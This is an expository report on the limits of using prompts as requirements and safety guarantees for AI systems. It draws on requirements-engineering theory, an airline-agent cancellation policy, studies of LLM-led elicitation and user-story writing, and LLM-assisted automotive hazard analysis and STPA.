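# Prompt engineering as a source of requirements for AI systems, and its limits as a safety guarantee

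## What requirements, specifications and prompts are

Prompt engineering is the practice of writing and revising prompts, the natural-language text that people give to a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program that produces text in reply to text. A prompt may be a single question or a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes for an application and that accompany every conversation. Requirements engineering is a much older branch of software engineering that involves finding out what people need from a system and writing it down precisely enough to build and check the system. The two now overlap because developers put into prompts what they used to put into requirements documents, and because they ask models to draft those documents.

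This report examines how far prompts can turn informal intent into requirements that a system reliably meets. It tests the claim that prompting can make a system mostly work and can produce a useful set of requirements, but cannot by itself provide the guarantees that come from formal requirements, verification and traceability (a record that links each requirement to its source, the code that implements it and the tests that check it). Judging that claim requires some understanding of what engineers meant by a guarantee before prompts existed.

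### The world, the machine and the argument that joins them

The usual starting point is Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave says it shows that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing" that matters. A requirement, in this sense, is a condition that people want to hold in the world once the system is running. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) gives the example of a theatre that wants no seat double-booked, which one can state without mentioning a computer. A specification describes what the machine must do where it interacts with the world, in terms of the signals it receives and sends. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from Zave and Jackson's paper, adds that a specification should be directly implementable.

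Wishes about the world and instructions to a machine do not meet unless something joins them. Domain assumptions do this: they are statements about the surroundings that should hold whatever the machine does. The relation among the three is

W, S ⊢ R

where W stands for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. (Jackson writes E, for environment, in place of W.) The sign ⊢ means entailment. Anyone who accepts W and S must be able to deduce R from them, with no further knowledge of the world.

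Jackson works this through for a lift. The requirement is that the car come to the floor where someone pressed the button. The control program cannot observe the car directly, but it can switch a motor and read a sensor at each floor. Two of the assumptions are that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If worn brakes let the car rise 12 inches instead, the program still meets its specification, but passengers face a step of nearly four inches.

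Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* calls such deductions satisfaction arguments and shows that a valid one can still reach a false conclusion if an assumption is false. His example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver then wants to pull away. But air conditioning also raises the engine speed on a hot day. He suggests that a false assumption may also explain an Airbus A320 incident at Warsaw, where the braking logic relied on the wheels turning if and only if the plane was moving along the runway. That assumption fails when a plane skids on a film of water.

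### An airline assistant with two rules

Consider an airline that lets an LLM answer its customers and gives it tools for looking up and cancelling bookings. An LLM that acts through tools in this way is an agent. Researchers have built this one as a test case, and *τ²-Bench* (2025) prints the policy it has to follow. The cancellation rule is exact. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the assistant must not cancel and has to hand the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel when at least one of four conditions holds:

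- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline itself cancelled the flight;
- the booking is in business class;
- the customer has travel insurance and the insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

Every case therefore depends only on flown segments, timing, fare class, whether insurance covers the stated reason, and whether the airline cancelled the flight. The policy also warns that the booking software does not check any of this, so the assistant must do so before it cancels.

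The rule is exact, but it relies on assumptions about the world. The airline's requirement is that customers get out of a booking only when they are entitled to. The specification is that the assistant cancels only when the booking record and the stated reason satisfy the rule. Meeting the specification guarantees the requirement only if the airline's records are right and customers give their true reasons. For example, the insurance covers health and weather, so a healthy customer can get a cancellation by claiming to be ill. The assistant has then followed the specification, but the requirement has not been met.

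The other rule, that the assistant should treat distressed customers considerately, does not come from the benchmark's policy, but any airline would want it. Jackson asks that a specification reduce to statements of the form "whenever this condition is true, do that" or "whenever this condition is true, do not permit that", where the machine can evaluate the condition from what has passed between it and the world. The cancellation rule fits this form: whenever a booking is ineligible, do not permit its cancellation. The rule about distressed customers does not, because distress is a state of the customer and the assistant sees only typed words. "Considerately" is even harder to evaluate, since two experienced supervisors could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the assistant was considerate.

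The difference between "flight" and "consideration" is one of degree. Jackson insists that the basic terms of a description pick out things that people can recognise reliably, and he uses an airline to show how hard that is. To apply a rule that depends on whether the customer has flown "any portion of the flight", someone must answer questions such as whether a cancelled flight is still a flight and whether two planes can fly the two legs of one flight. An airline can settle these questions once, in the design of its database, but nobody knows how to do the same for consideration.

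### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Engineers do it in three ways, and the three differ in how much they cover.

Tests run the system on chosen inputs and compare the results with what the specification requires. They can cover only finitely many inputs, which is enough for some programs. Ordinary code that computes the cancellation rule needs six yes-or-no facts (flown, recent, cancelled by the airline, business class, insured, reason covered), so a tester can try all 64 combinations in an instant. The assistant takes conversations as its input, and there are too many possible conversations to test them all.

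Runtime checks examine each execution as it happens. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put small programs between the benchmark's airline agent and its booking tools. Each program reads the proposed action and the current record, and refuses the action if it breaks a rule. The paper describes the result as a guarantee that, in every run where the check applies, a known forbidden change will not go through. This does not guarantee that the agent then serves the customer well. The method can enforce rules about cancellations, but not rules that call for human judgment, such as treating customers considerately.

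A proof covers all inputs that meet its stated conditions, and is made by analysing the program without running it. A proof that the cancellation code computes the rule correctly when the records are accurate does not show that the records are accurate, or that the model deciding when to call the code will behave correctly. A proof also needs a specification in a formal language, one with exact semantics that a machine can process. For agents, such results are still partial. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement and concludes that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan over a whole task.

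All three take the specification as given. Validation means checking whether it is the right one, or, as *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) puts it, whether an organisation has the right requirements. The airline policy shows why this is a separate question. A delay is not among the four grounds for cancelling, yet the compensation section provides for a voucher when a customer with a delayed flight wants to change or cancel the reservation, to be issued after the assistant has made the change or cancellation. This leaves it unclear whether a long delay entitles an uninsured economy passenger to cancel. Under the cancellation rule alone it does not, and a flawless verification would confirm that the assistant refuses such passengers every time, but only the airline can decide whether it wants them refused.

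### Two jobs for a prompt

A prompt can be the specification that a model reads while it runs. The airline policy is used this way, since the developer gives the text to the model, which is supposed to act on it. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with emotional customers, also supplies an airline policy word for word as the system prompt. In older practice, a programmer translated the specification into code, and the machine ran the code. Now the model receives the specification itself and has to interpret it again in each conversation. *FASTRIC* (2025) welcomes this change on the grounds that models can execute natural-language instructions directly. It proposes to measure conformance from records of what the model did, whereas formal methods would require a proof.

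In the Zave–Jackson relation, the argument that domain assumptions W and specification S together ensure requirement R presupposes a machine that satisfies S. With conventional code, engineers can aim to establish this once for each version. With a running prompt, they usually have only the share of trials in which the model followed the text. Even a perfect satisfaction argument then guarantees the requirement only in the runs where the model complied.

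Breaux and Singhal note that people who write prompts as programs now use "requirement" to mean an instruction that constrains the model's output. In Zave and Jackson's terms, such an instruction belongs to the specification, while the requirement still concerns things in the world, such as the passenger and the fare.

A prompt can also instruct a model to write requirements for people and tools to use. *From Specifications to Prompts* (Vogelsang, 2024) describes several such tasks, including asking a model whether a passage of a design document implements a given requirement, and why. The output is a draft that somebody can read, correct or discard before anything depends on it, so errors do less harm, provided that somebody does read it.

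A specification can be used much like a prompt. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had an LLM write a 926-word specification of a coding agent, a program that writes software on request. The text was short enough for one engineer to audit in under five minutes. Anthropic's Claude Code built the agent from it, and that agent then built another from the same text. In this case the model read the specification while building a program, so the result was code that engineers could test or analyse in the ordinary way.

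Whichever role the prompt plays, the model interprets any vague wording. Vogelsang gives the example of a dice game in which a player loses if their points are "too low". When asked to program the game, ChatGPT set the limit at zero without asking what was meant or mentioning that it had made a choice. Zero is a sensible guess, but the person who wrote the prompt would have had to read the code to learn that ChatGPT had guessed.

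### What people expect of prompts

Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist known for his work on program correctness, holds that prompt engineering is requirements engineering and so shares its difficulty. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) argues that traditional projects got by with incomplete and slightly wrong requirements because programmers applied common sense, but that such requirements may no longer be good enough when a machine generates the code from them. Using a calculation that goes back to Edsger Dijkstra, he points out that if each of a thousand modules has an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole has about a 37% chance, and with five thousand modules the chance drops below 1%. The calculation is only an illustration, since real errors are not independent and teams find and repair many of them, but it shows why he wants models to propose formal specifications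 along with code, and proof tools to check the code against them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) makes a similar argument and calls the distance between an informal request and what the program does the "intent gap".

Meyer discusses software written by models. The closest counterpart for prompts that run is *Specifications* (2024), in which Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues call for specifications of model components. They separate a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check the result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, since anyone can substitute the answer back into the equation. Many prompts state the task loosely and give no way to check the answer. The paper's examples include the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about a refund, which the airline eventually had to honour.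 Stoica and colleagues suggest specifying the policies against which a system can verify its answers. The cancellation rule could easily have both kinds of specification, but considerate treatment has only part of one. They count the freedom to be vague among the main strengths of LLMs and do not want to eliminate ambiguity, but they argue that nobody can build dependable systems from parts whose expected behaviour is unclear. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) makes the narrower point that natural language is not rigorous enough for deterministic validation.

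Programs have always started from natural language, most of it fuzzy and incomplete, as the engineer Marc Brooker (2025) points out. Developers could usually work from it because they knew the context and could ask whether the customer wanted the mean or the median. This is the best support for the hope that an agent which reads plain language makes formal specification unnecessary, although Brooker does not go that far. A model can ask questions too, but some of what developers knew was never written down. Breaux and Singhal expect models to do poorly on this unwritten knowledge, because unspoken needs are scarce in the text from which models learn. O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* rejects the stronger claim that detailed specifications are now "old-world overhead". It argues that a rough prompt only moves the work into rounds of correction, in which a person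 has to judge each result against the real goal.

*Position*, a paper arguing that natural language cannot entirely replace formal languages, tries to locate the boundary between the two. It proves, within its own mathematical framework, that beyond some degree of specificity, requirements take more effort to express in natural language than in a formal one. The cancellation rule is hard for a different reason. Its four conditions and exception take hardly more room in English than in logic, but the model may not apply them every time. Considerate treatment has no formula, so it can only be described in plain language. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), a proposal for files that set out what AI agents may do on a website, makes a similar division. It has exact rules for a site's resources and plain-language guidelines for conduct such as automated bulk booking, and it acknowledges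 that the guidelines are harder to enforce.

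## Using prompts to draw out and write requirements

Somebody has to write the airline's policy before an assistant can follow it. Requirements engineers call the first part of this work elicitation, which means finding out what people need, usually by interviewing them. Elicitation takes time and skilled interviewers. A developer can now prompt a language model to ask the questions and draft the requirements, while people answer the questions and choose which requirements to keep.

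### From a rough idea to a list

Suppose the airline's head of customer service starts with a rough idea that the assistant should cancel bookings when the rules allow it and be nice to people who are upset. A developer gives this idea to a model, with a prompt telling it to act as an interviewer. The model generates questions, the head of customer service answers them, and the model turns the answers into candidate requirements. These are often written as user stories, which are single sentences of the form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". The model or a person then merges duplicates and marks candidates that conflict, and people at the airline decide what to keep.

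The useful questions are the ones that the rough idea leaves open, such as whether a long delay entitles an uninsured economy passenger to cancel. A good interviewer would also ask what should happen when the two wishes collide, as when a bereaved customer wants to cancel an ineligible booking. Customer service may want the assistant to make an exception, and the finance department may not. A model can point out the conflict, but only the airline can settle it. The result might look like this:

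| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Cancel bookings when the rules allow it. | The assistant checks the booking record and the customer's stated reason against the whole cancellation rule before it cancels. |
| (not mentioned) | A delay does not by itself entitle a customer to cancel. |
| Be nice to people who are upset. | If a customer mentions a death or a serious illness, the assistant acknowledges it before asking for booking details. |
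| (not mentioned) | The assistant never makes an exception to the cancellation rule. It offers to pass a bereaved customer to a supervisor, who may. |

Most of the statements in the right-hand column are specifications in Zave and Jackson's sense, but the studies below call all such statements requirements. The third row replaces "nice" with an act that a reader can look for in a transcript, but that act is only a small part of what the head of customer service meant.

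### What a model finds out by asking

Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, built an automated interviewer from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One version had a three-sentence prompt that told the model to "bombard" the stakeholder (anyone with an interest in the system) with questions, but only one at a time, or two on the same topic. The other had a long prompt with a five-step interview guide. The participants, mostly computer science students, played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort in 33 chat interviews. The researchers compared each interview's summary with a reference list they had written, which had 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resort. The short prompt did slightly but not significantly better, drawing out 60.9% of the requirements fully and another 12.8% in part.

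Korn and colleagues also compared the chatbot with student interviewers by how often raters noticed mistakes such as overlong questions or a missing summary. For the students, they used ratings of 18 interviews that the students had led in an earlier study, after some training. The chatbot made about as many mistakes as the students. The study does not compare how many requirements each found, so there is no human figure to compare with the chatbot's 73.7%. It also does not include professional analysts.

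Some questions would suit any project, such as asking who else might have useful views. Others followed up an answer; an interviewer for the airline might ask how staff recognise that a customer is upset. A third kind introduced a new idea, such as whether the assistant should offer a voucher to customers it has to refuse. With the short prompt, about 60% of questions followed up an answer or introduced an idea, compared with 43% with the long one. New ideas help people who do not know what they want, but they also steer them. When one participant could not say how a customer would make a booking and asked for help, the chatbot supplied a step-by-step scenario. When a requirement is added this way, the stakeholder has only accepted the model's suggestion.

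Korn and colleagues also saw the chatbot quote a price for a project without any basis. When participants showed impatience, the chatbot ended the interview quickly and sometimes skipped the question about whom else to consult. For the airline, skipping that question could mean leaving out the finance department, which is consulted only if somebody thinks of it. The researchers add that typed interviews lose tone of voice and hesitation, from which a human interviewer can sense that there is more to ask about.

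Needs that people do not mention are harder to find, and some kinds are much harder than others. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), a test environment for model interviewers, reports that models uncovered a moderate share of the unstated requirements about interaction and content, but less than 1% of those about style in nearly every model and setting. Style here means matters such as visual appearance, so the result does not apply directly to considerate treatment. But both are matters of taste, and an interviewer who does not ask about them may never hear about them.

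*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) applies a language model to transcripts of twelve stakeholder interviews from an industrial cybersecurity setting. For requirements that the speakers had stated, the model reached an average F1 score of 84.4%, which combines the share of extracted requirements that were correct with the share of stated requirements that it found. The model also inferred requirements that nobody had stated, and domain experts saw useful automation or time savings in 75% of these on average. Each requirement links to the passage behind it, so a reader can check the inference. The 75% covers only the requirements that the model inferred, so the number of unspoken needs it missed is unknown.

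### Model-written lists against human ones

*Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment with language models in place of students. In the original, 30 students each interviewed a customer about software for running a summer camp, then wrote at least 50 user stories. A researcher played the customer, answering from a list of 53 stories that domain experts had written and the students never saw. In the repeat, ten models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation each did the students' task 30 times, while another copy of the same model played the customer with the 53 stories in its prompt. The models wrote 13,958 stories.

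To score a list X against the reference list Y, the researchers calculated

coverage(X, Y) = 100 × (number of stories in Y that have a match in X) ÷ (number of stories in Y)

A separate model turns each sentence into a row of numbers, giving similar rows to sentences with similar meanings. Two stories match if their cosine similarity, which measures how closely their rows agree, reaches a threshold. Diversity is 100 minus the coverage of one list by another from the same source, averaged over all pairs of lists. The researchers also had Claude 3 Opus mark the stories for clarity, consistency and similar qualities, and counted a story as rejected if it failed on any of them.

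| Source | Coverage at threshold 0.8 | Coverage at threshold 0.85 | Diversity | Stories rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models (lowest to highest) | 58–96% | 17–89% | 44–75% | 17–77% |
| Students | 53% | 15% | 99% | 15% |
| Experts' reference list | – | – | – | 9% |

Every model covered more of the reference list than the students did, and the best two missed only 2 of its 53 stories at the looser threshold. That threshold is generous, since people who checked 40 pairs with a similarity of 0.8 or more judged only 29 to have the same meaning. The measure is also sensitive to wording. Any two students' lists overlapped by less than 2% on average, although all the students had asked about the same product and the customer had answered from the same list. They are unlikely to have learned almost entirely different things, so some of their measured diversity and low coverage probably comes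 from expressing the same needs in different words.

Even so, the models' lists resembled one another far more than the students' did, and Quattrocchi and colleagues see this as a reason for caution in early work, when breadth matters most. They also found that many models gave requirements without reasons. On a three-point scale for clarity of rationale, GPT-4 averaged 1.54 and the students 2.68. The people who later choose between conflicting requirements need those reasons. If the airline's list contains only the rule that the assistant must never make exceptions, nobody can tell whether the rule is meant to prevent fraud or to leave hard decisions to a supervisor.

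Merging duplicates is a substantial task with at least some models. An automatic checker flagged repetition in 23% of one model's stories and in fewer than 0.1% of another's. Conflicts are harder to find because two requirements can clash without sharing a word. Quattrocchi and colleagues cite work by Fantechi and others, who used ChatGPT to search requirements for inconsistencies and concluded that a model could speed up the search but not replace expert judgement.

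### Putting the draft back in front of people

Only the people whose needs are at stake can say whether a draft expresses them. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) therefore had 26 participants judge revisions of their own requirements. Each participant wrote five user stories for a new programming environment, a kind of software they all used. GPT-4o, acting as a product owner and given details of the participant's background, rewrote the stories. The participants then compared the original and revised versions of their own stories, 130 pairs in all.

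Participants preferred the revisions for readability, reasoning, lack of ambiguity and fit with what they had meant. The median rating on all four was "better". In 43% of cases they said the revision had brought out something important that they had not written down, and in 35% that it had helped them understand their own requirement. Fit with what they had meant improved the least, and some participants complained that the revisions had lost meaning or focus.

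Participants found factual or logical errors in 7 of the 130 revisions. The 10 more experienced participants reported six of these across 50 revisions, while the 16 less experienced ones reported one across 80. Nothing suggests that the model made fewer errors for novices, so the more likely explanation, which Mircea and colleagues also favour, is that experienced people are better at noticing errors. If so, the true number is probably above seven. The ratings may also be unreliable because participants knew which version came from an AI, and because reading a polished sentence can convince people that it says what they meant all along.

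The process relies on people to make the final selection, but there are signs that help from a model can make them worse at it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports evidence that LLMs negatively affect requirements inspection, in which people read requirements to find defects.

### Teaching people to say what they want

If prompts fall short because people leave requirements out, training people to state them should help. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, a randomised trial with 30 novices. In their approach, requirement-oriented prompt engineering (ROPE), people focus on stating complete and correct requirements and leave phrasing and other prompting tricks to software.

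In tests before and after training, participants saw a working game or sample chats from an assistant and wrote a prompt to reproduce the game or assistant. The researchers had a reference list of every feature the prompt had to mention. A participant's score was the average of the percentage of those features that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage that appeared in what GPT-4o produced from it. Half the participants trained with a program that compared their statements with the reference list and gave hints about whatever was missing or wrong. The others watched a tutorial on prompting and practised with ChatGPT.

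The ROPE group's average score rose about 19 points, from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the control group's rose 0.7 points. Most of the improvement came from fewer omissions, which fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per participant. Incorrect or ambiguous statements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. The trial compares two whole courses, and only one included tailored feedback, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the attention to requirements. The control group's conventional session, split between a video tutorial and practice with a chatbot, taught novices almost nothing about stating requirements.

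Ma and colleagues then ran all the prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular optimiser that rewrites prompts to improve them. This lifted the control group's gain to 7.3 points, still far short of the ROPE group's. The optimiser could guess conventional parts of a task, such as a message for a tied game. But one game crossed out the winning cells, and the optimiser did not add this to any of the 51 prompts that left it out. It also introduced errors, changing lettered lists to numbered ones for four of the five participants who asked for letters. Other optimisers might do better, though none can recover a preference that appears nowhere in its input. A stronger model did not remove the need for training either. With o3-mini producing the outputs, the gains were 23 points for the ROPE group and 2 for the control group.

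*REPROMPT* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a more ambitious optimiser that follows the steps of requirements engineering. One model interviews another, which answers in the user's place. A third model turns the resulting draft into a detailed prompt, and a fourth criticises it. The user has to confirm the result of each stage before the next begins. The researchers tried this on 20 one-line requests such as "I want a chess game", passed the prompts to a service that builds web applications, and had eight volunteers rate the results out of 7. Overall satisfaction with games rose from 3.10 for the bare request to 6.30, while for tools such as calculators it rose only from 6.20 to 6.50. With so few raters, small differences mean little, but the improvement in the games is large.

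A simulated user works well here because everyone agrees on the rules of chess, and they appear many times in a model's training data. For the airline assistant, a model could also infer some requirements, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. But it has no information about whether this airline lets supervisors make exceptions for bereaved customers, so a simulated head of customer service would have to make up the answer. The real head of customer service could correct that answer at the confirmation stage if it stood out.

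### What the scores measure

An international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, lists nine qualities of a good requirement. Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues (2026), in *ImReq*, built a tool on GPT-5.4 that checks a requirement against each of them and rewrites it if it fails. A reader can judge six of the qualities from the sentence alone:

- it has only one interpretation;
- it states a single capability;
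- it needs no further explanation;
- someone can confirm by a test or inspection that the system meets it;
- it has the right level of detail, without needless design constraints;
- it follows the agreed style.

The other three depend on the project: whether the requirement is correct (it represents what the stakeholder needs), feasible and necessary. If the user uploads no project documents, the tool marks these three as undetermined.

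Current models are very good at the first group. Ten practitioners in Thailand each ranked three versions of ten requirements without knowing the source of each version. In 100 rankings, the GPT-5.4 version came first 74 times, a version by a Gemini model 25 times and the original once. But a clearly worded requirement can still be wrong. The tool reports how similar each rewrite is to its original, and Inthongsuk and colleagues point out that a high similarity score cannot rule out an inserted "not" or a changed number, such as a rule that lets customers cancel within 42 hours of booking instead of 24.

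Faulty wording is sometimes harmless. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two earlier studies of the passive voice in requirements. It badly affected the work of students who were new to the material in one study, but practitioners at a company in the other rarely had trouble with it because they knew the system. In the paper's own experiment, 31 practitioners rated requirements that GPT-5.5 had written from a short description of each person's work. The practitioners found these more typical of their work than requirements from public collections, and deliberately added wording faults had no effect on how typical they seemed. The GPT-5.5 requirements were entirely synthetic, so a requirement can look familiar to an expert even if nobody has ever needed it.

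None of these checks can find a missing requirement, because they examine only what was written. Comparing the output with a reference list can reveal some omissions, but only of items on the list. Quattrocchi and colleagues warn that their 53 stories represent only part of what the camp's stakeholders might want, mostly the standard part. A model that sticks to familiar features will score well against such a list, while a student's original idea earns no credit. The interview and user-story experiments also gave each interviewer a single customer, so no two stakeholders could disagree. *Prompt Engineering for Requirements Engineering* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 35 studies and describes a fragmented field in which isolated measures of success can hide a method's practical limits.

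There is evidence that lists written by people have the same faults. Before training, the novices in the ROPE trial scored under 25% on tasks where they could see every feature. All ten practitioners in the *ImReq* study reported problems with ambiguous requirements and nine with incomplete ones, and none used a formal checklist when reviewing. Mircea and colleagues cite a study by Hymel and Johnson in which fifty people had a human expert and GPT-4 each turn their project idea into requirements. The participants rated GPT-4's version closer to what they wanted and about as complete. People wrote the reference lists too. For an airline whose alternative is a policy written in a hurry by one manager, a model-led interview is very likely an improvement.

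The reply is weaker on how the gaps are distributed. Several people who write lists separately tend to overlook different things, so comparing their lists reveals some of the omissions. Repeated runs of one model produce lists that are much more alike, so a second run is a poorer check on the first. Using different models helps. The ten models in the user-story experiment together covered 52 of the 53 reference stories even at the stricter threshold, but the customer had all 53 in its prompt. At the airline, if the head of customer service never mentions bereaved passengers and no model's questions cover them, the requirement will be missing from every list, and comparing the lists will not reveal the omission.

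## Using prompts to find hazards and derive safety requirements

Interviews only collect needs that people think to mention, and people rarely mention an accident that has not happened yet. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a car-rental company in Washington State that tried to deter thieves by fitting its cars with a device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived. Asking the company what it wanted would have led to the same device. Leveson and Thomas use cases like this to show that a system can cause a loss even when every part works as designed.

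Safety engineers therefore start by deciding which losses are unacceptable. They then search for situations that could lead to those losses, a step called hazard analysis, and write requirements to prevent those situations or limit the damage. The car industry's standard method starts from malfunctions, while a newer method, STPA, starts from commands.

### From a malfunction to a safety goal

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. It requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) early in development, which engineers carry out in six steps:

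1. They describe the function, such as automatic emergency braking, and what it interacts with.
2. They list possible malfunctions, often with the help of guide words. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), an analysis of automated vehicles in a depot, uses "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent".
3. They combine malfunctions with driving situations to get hazardous events.
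4. They rate each event for severity (how serious the injuries could be), exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (how well the driver or others could avoid the harm).
5. They look up the three ratings in a table, which gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The level determines how rigorous the development has to be.
6. They write a safety goal, a top-level requirement that says what must not happen without prescribing a technical solution.

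Severity runs from S0 to S3, exposure from E0 to E4 and controllability from C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control. If none of the ratings is zero, the level in the table depends only on their sum. A sum of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the most demanding. A lower sum is labelled QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality procedures are enough.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, give an example in which the powertrain suddenly produces unrequested torque. The car is slowing down at 40 km/h near a junction, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. Experts rated the event S3, E4 and C1, choosing C1 because the car is already slowing and the driver has room to react. The sum is 8, so the level is B. A language model agreed on severity and exposure but chose C3, which raised the sum to 10 and the level to D. Any program can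 look up the level once the ratings are set, so a model's value depends on how well it chooses the ratings.

### What models can describe and what they can rate

SAFARI is a benchmark built from 3,000 HARA records that certified safety engineers produced in industrial projects. All the records concern one malfunction, unintended drive torque, in different situations. The model receives the malfunction, its effect on the vehicle, and details such as the manoeuvre, weather, speeds and distances. It must describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then assign the ratings and write a safety goal. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did this for 1,000 test records under two prompts. One prompt contained three solved examples, and the other added an instruction to reason in writing before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

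Another model graded the written answers from 0 to 1 against the experts' versions, and its grades closely tracked those of certified engineers on a sample of 180. Wu and colleagues scored the ratings with macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over all classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. They also wrote a short program with simple rules, such as assigning S3 whenever the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist.

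| Subtask | Measure | Best of 18 model-and-prompt combinations | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the people at risk | Grade | 1.000 | – |
| Explaining how the event unfolds | Grade | 0.200 | – |
| Writing the safety goal | Grade | 0.557 | – |
| Severity | Macro-F1 | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Exposure | Macro-F1 | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Controllability | Macro-F1 | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| Integrity level | Macro-F1 | 0.261 | 0.171 |

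Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to exploring and documenting hazards than to assessing risk on their own. The low scores on ratings support their doubts about risk assessment, especially as the simple rules outscored 13 of the 18 combinations on controllability and 12 on severity. Their view that models suit exploring and documenting hazards needs qualifying, because models almost always named the right people but none scored above 0.2 for explaining how the event unfolds.

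In one case, the engineers wrote that the car generates drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and rear-ends the vehicle ahead. The model's version reads well but omits the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver can stop in time. The paper's summary of the situation mentions the distance but not the slope, so the grading may partly penalise the model for omitting a detail it never received.

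Asking for written reasoning made models more likely to rate events as QM when experts had placed them at level A, B or C. Across the nine models, this happened in 14.9% of cases without written reasoning and 41.0% with it. For level C, the highest in the data, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. This error is dangerous because the standard requires no safety goal for a QM event, so a wrong QM has much the same effect as missing the hazard. Accuracy alone does not reveal this problem. One Qwen model's accuracy on the integrity level rose from 23.7% to 53.3% with written reasoning, the best result, probably in part because QM is so common in the data that choosing it is often correct.

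Two engineers reviewed each record and agreed about 90% of the time, so the ratings are not arbitrary. But they were checking existing ratings, and engineers rating from scratch might agree less. The benchmark also supplies the malfunction, so it cannot show whether a model would have found the hazard unaided.

### An early trial of the whole process

Two years earlier, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, had given GPT-4 the whole task. Their program passed a description of a function through a chain of prompts that had the model identify malfunctions and situations, assign ratings and write safety goals, all in less than a day. They tested it on a function that avoids collisions by steering. In a preliminary trial, the model had identified sensible hazards for the widely documented automatic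 emergency braking, but incorrect ones for this newer function. Good results on a well-documented system may therefore reflect descriptions of that system in the model's training data.

Nine safety experts from three companies reviewed 20 of the hazardous events without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. Some of their 71 comments concerned wording, such as overlapping safety goals or the vague phrase "when necessary", and others concerned gaps. One reviewer asked whether the analysis had covered sharp turns, where an unwanted manoeuvre could make the car unstable. Another found it difficult to tell whether the scenarios were complete, and later described finding them as "more like a craft", with no systematic method so far. When the researchers revealed that a model had done the work, one of the two harshest reviewers said that engineers could not rely on it but could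 use it as a guide.

The researchers then added a car company's internal process description to the prompts, which improved the output considerably. Four of the company's engineers tried the tool on an unpublished function. The tool now proposed four kinds of safety goal for each event: prevent the malfunction, keep the car out of the situation, make the event easier to control, or reduce its severity. The engineers found the goals adequate for a first version, although some were irrelevant and others covered the event only partly. Nouri and colleagues considered having the model filter out the irrelevant ones, but left this to the engineers because a filter might also discard goals that matter.

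### Working from commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed to find accidents in which no component fails. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The landing legs had produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded. Such signals were expected, but the software requirements did not mention them.

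The method has four steps:

1. Stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent. Analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Inverting a hazard gives a first constraint.
2. Analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who can send which commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. They ask how each command could lead to a hazard. The answers are unsafe control actions, and each one gives a more specific constraint.
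4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen or why a safe one might not take effect.

Losses can be anything that stakeholders find unacceptable, so the method also suits the airline assistant. Suppose the airline wants to prevent passengers from missing trips and anyone from losing money unfairly. The assistant is a controller, and "cancel booking" is one of its commands. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

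| How the command is unsafe | "Cancel booking" |
|---|---|
| Not giving it causes a hazard | An entitled customer asks to cancel, but the assistant leaves the booking in place until the flight has gone. |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The assistant cancels the trip of a customer who only wanted to know the refund. |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant cancels the old booking before it has secured a seat on the new flight. |
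| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, because cancelling is a single step. |
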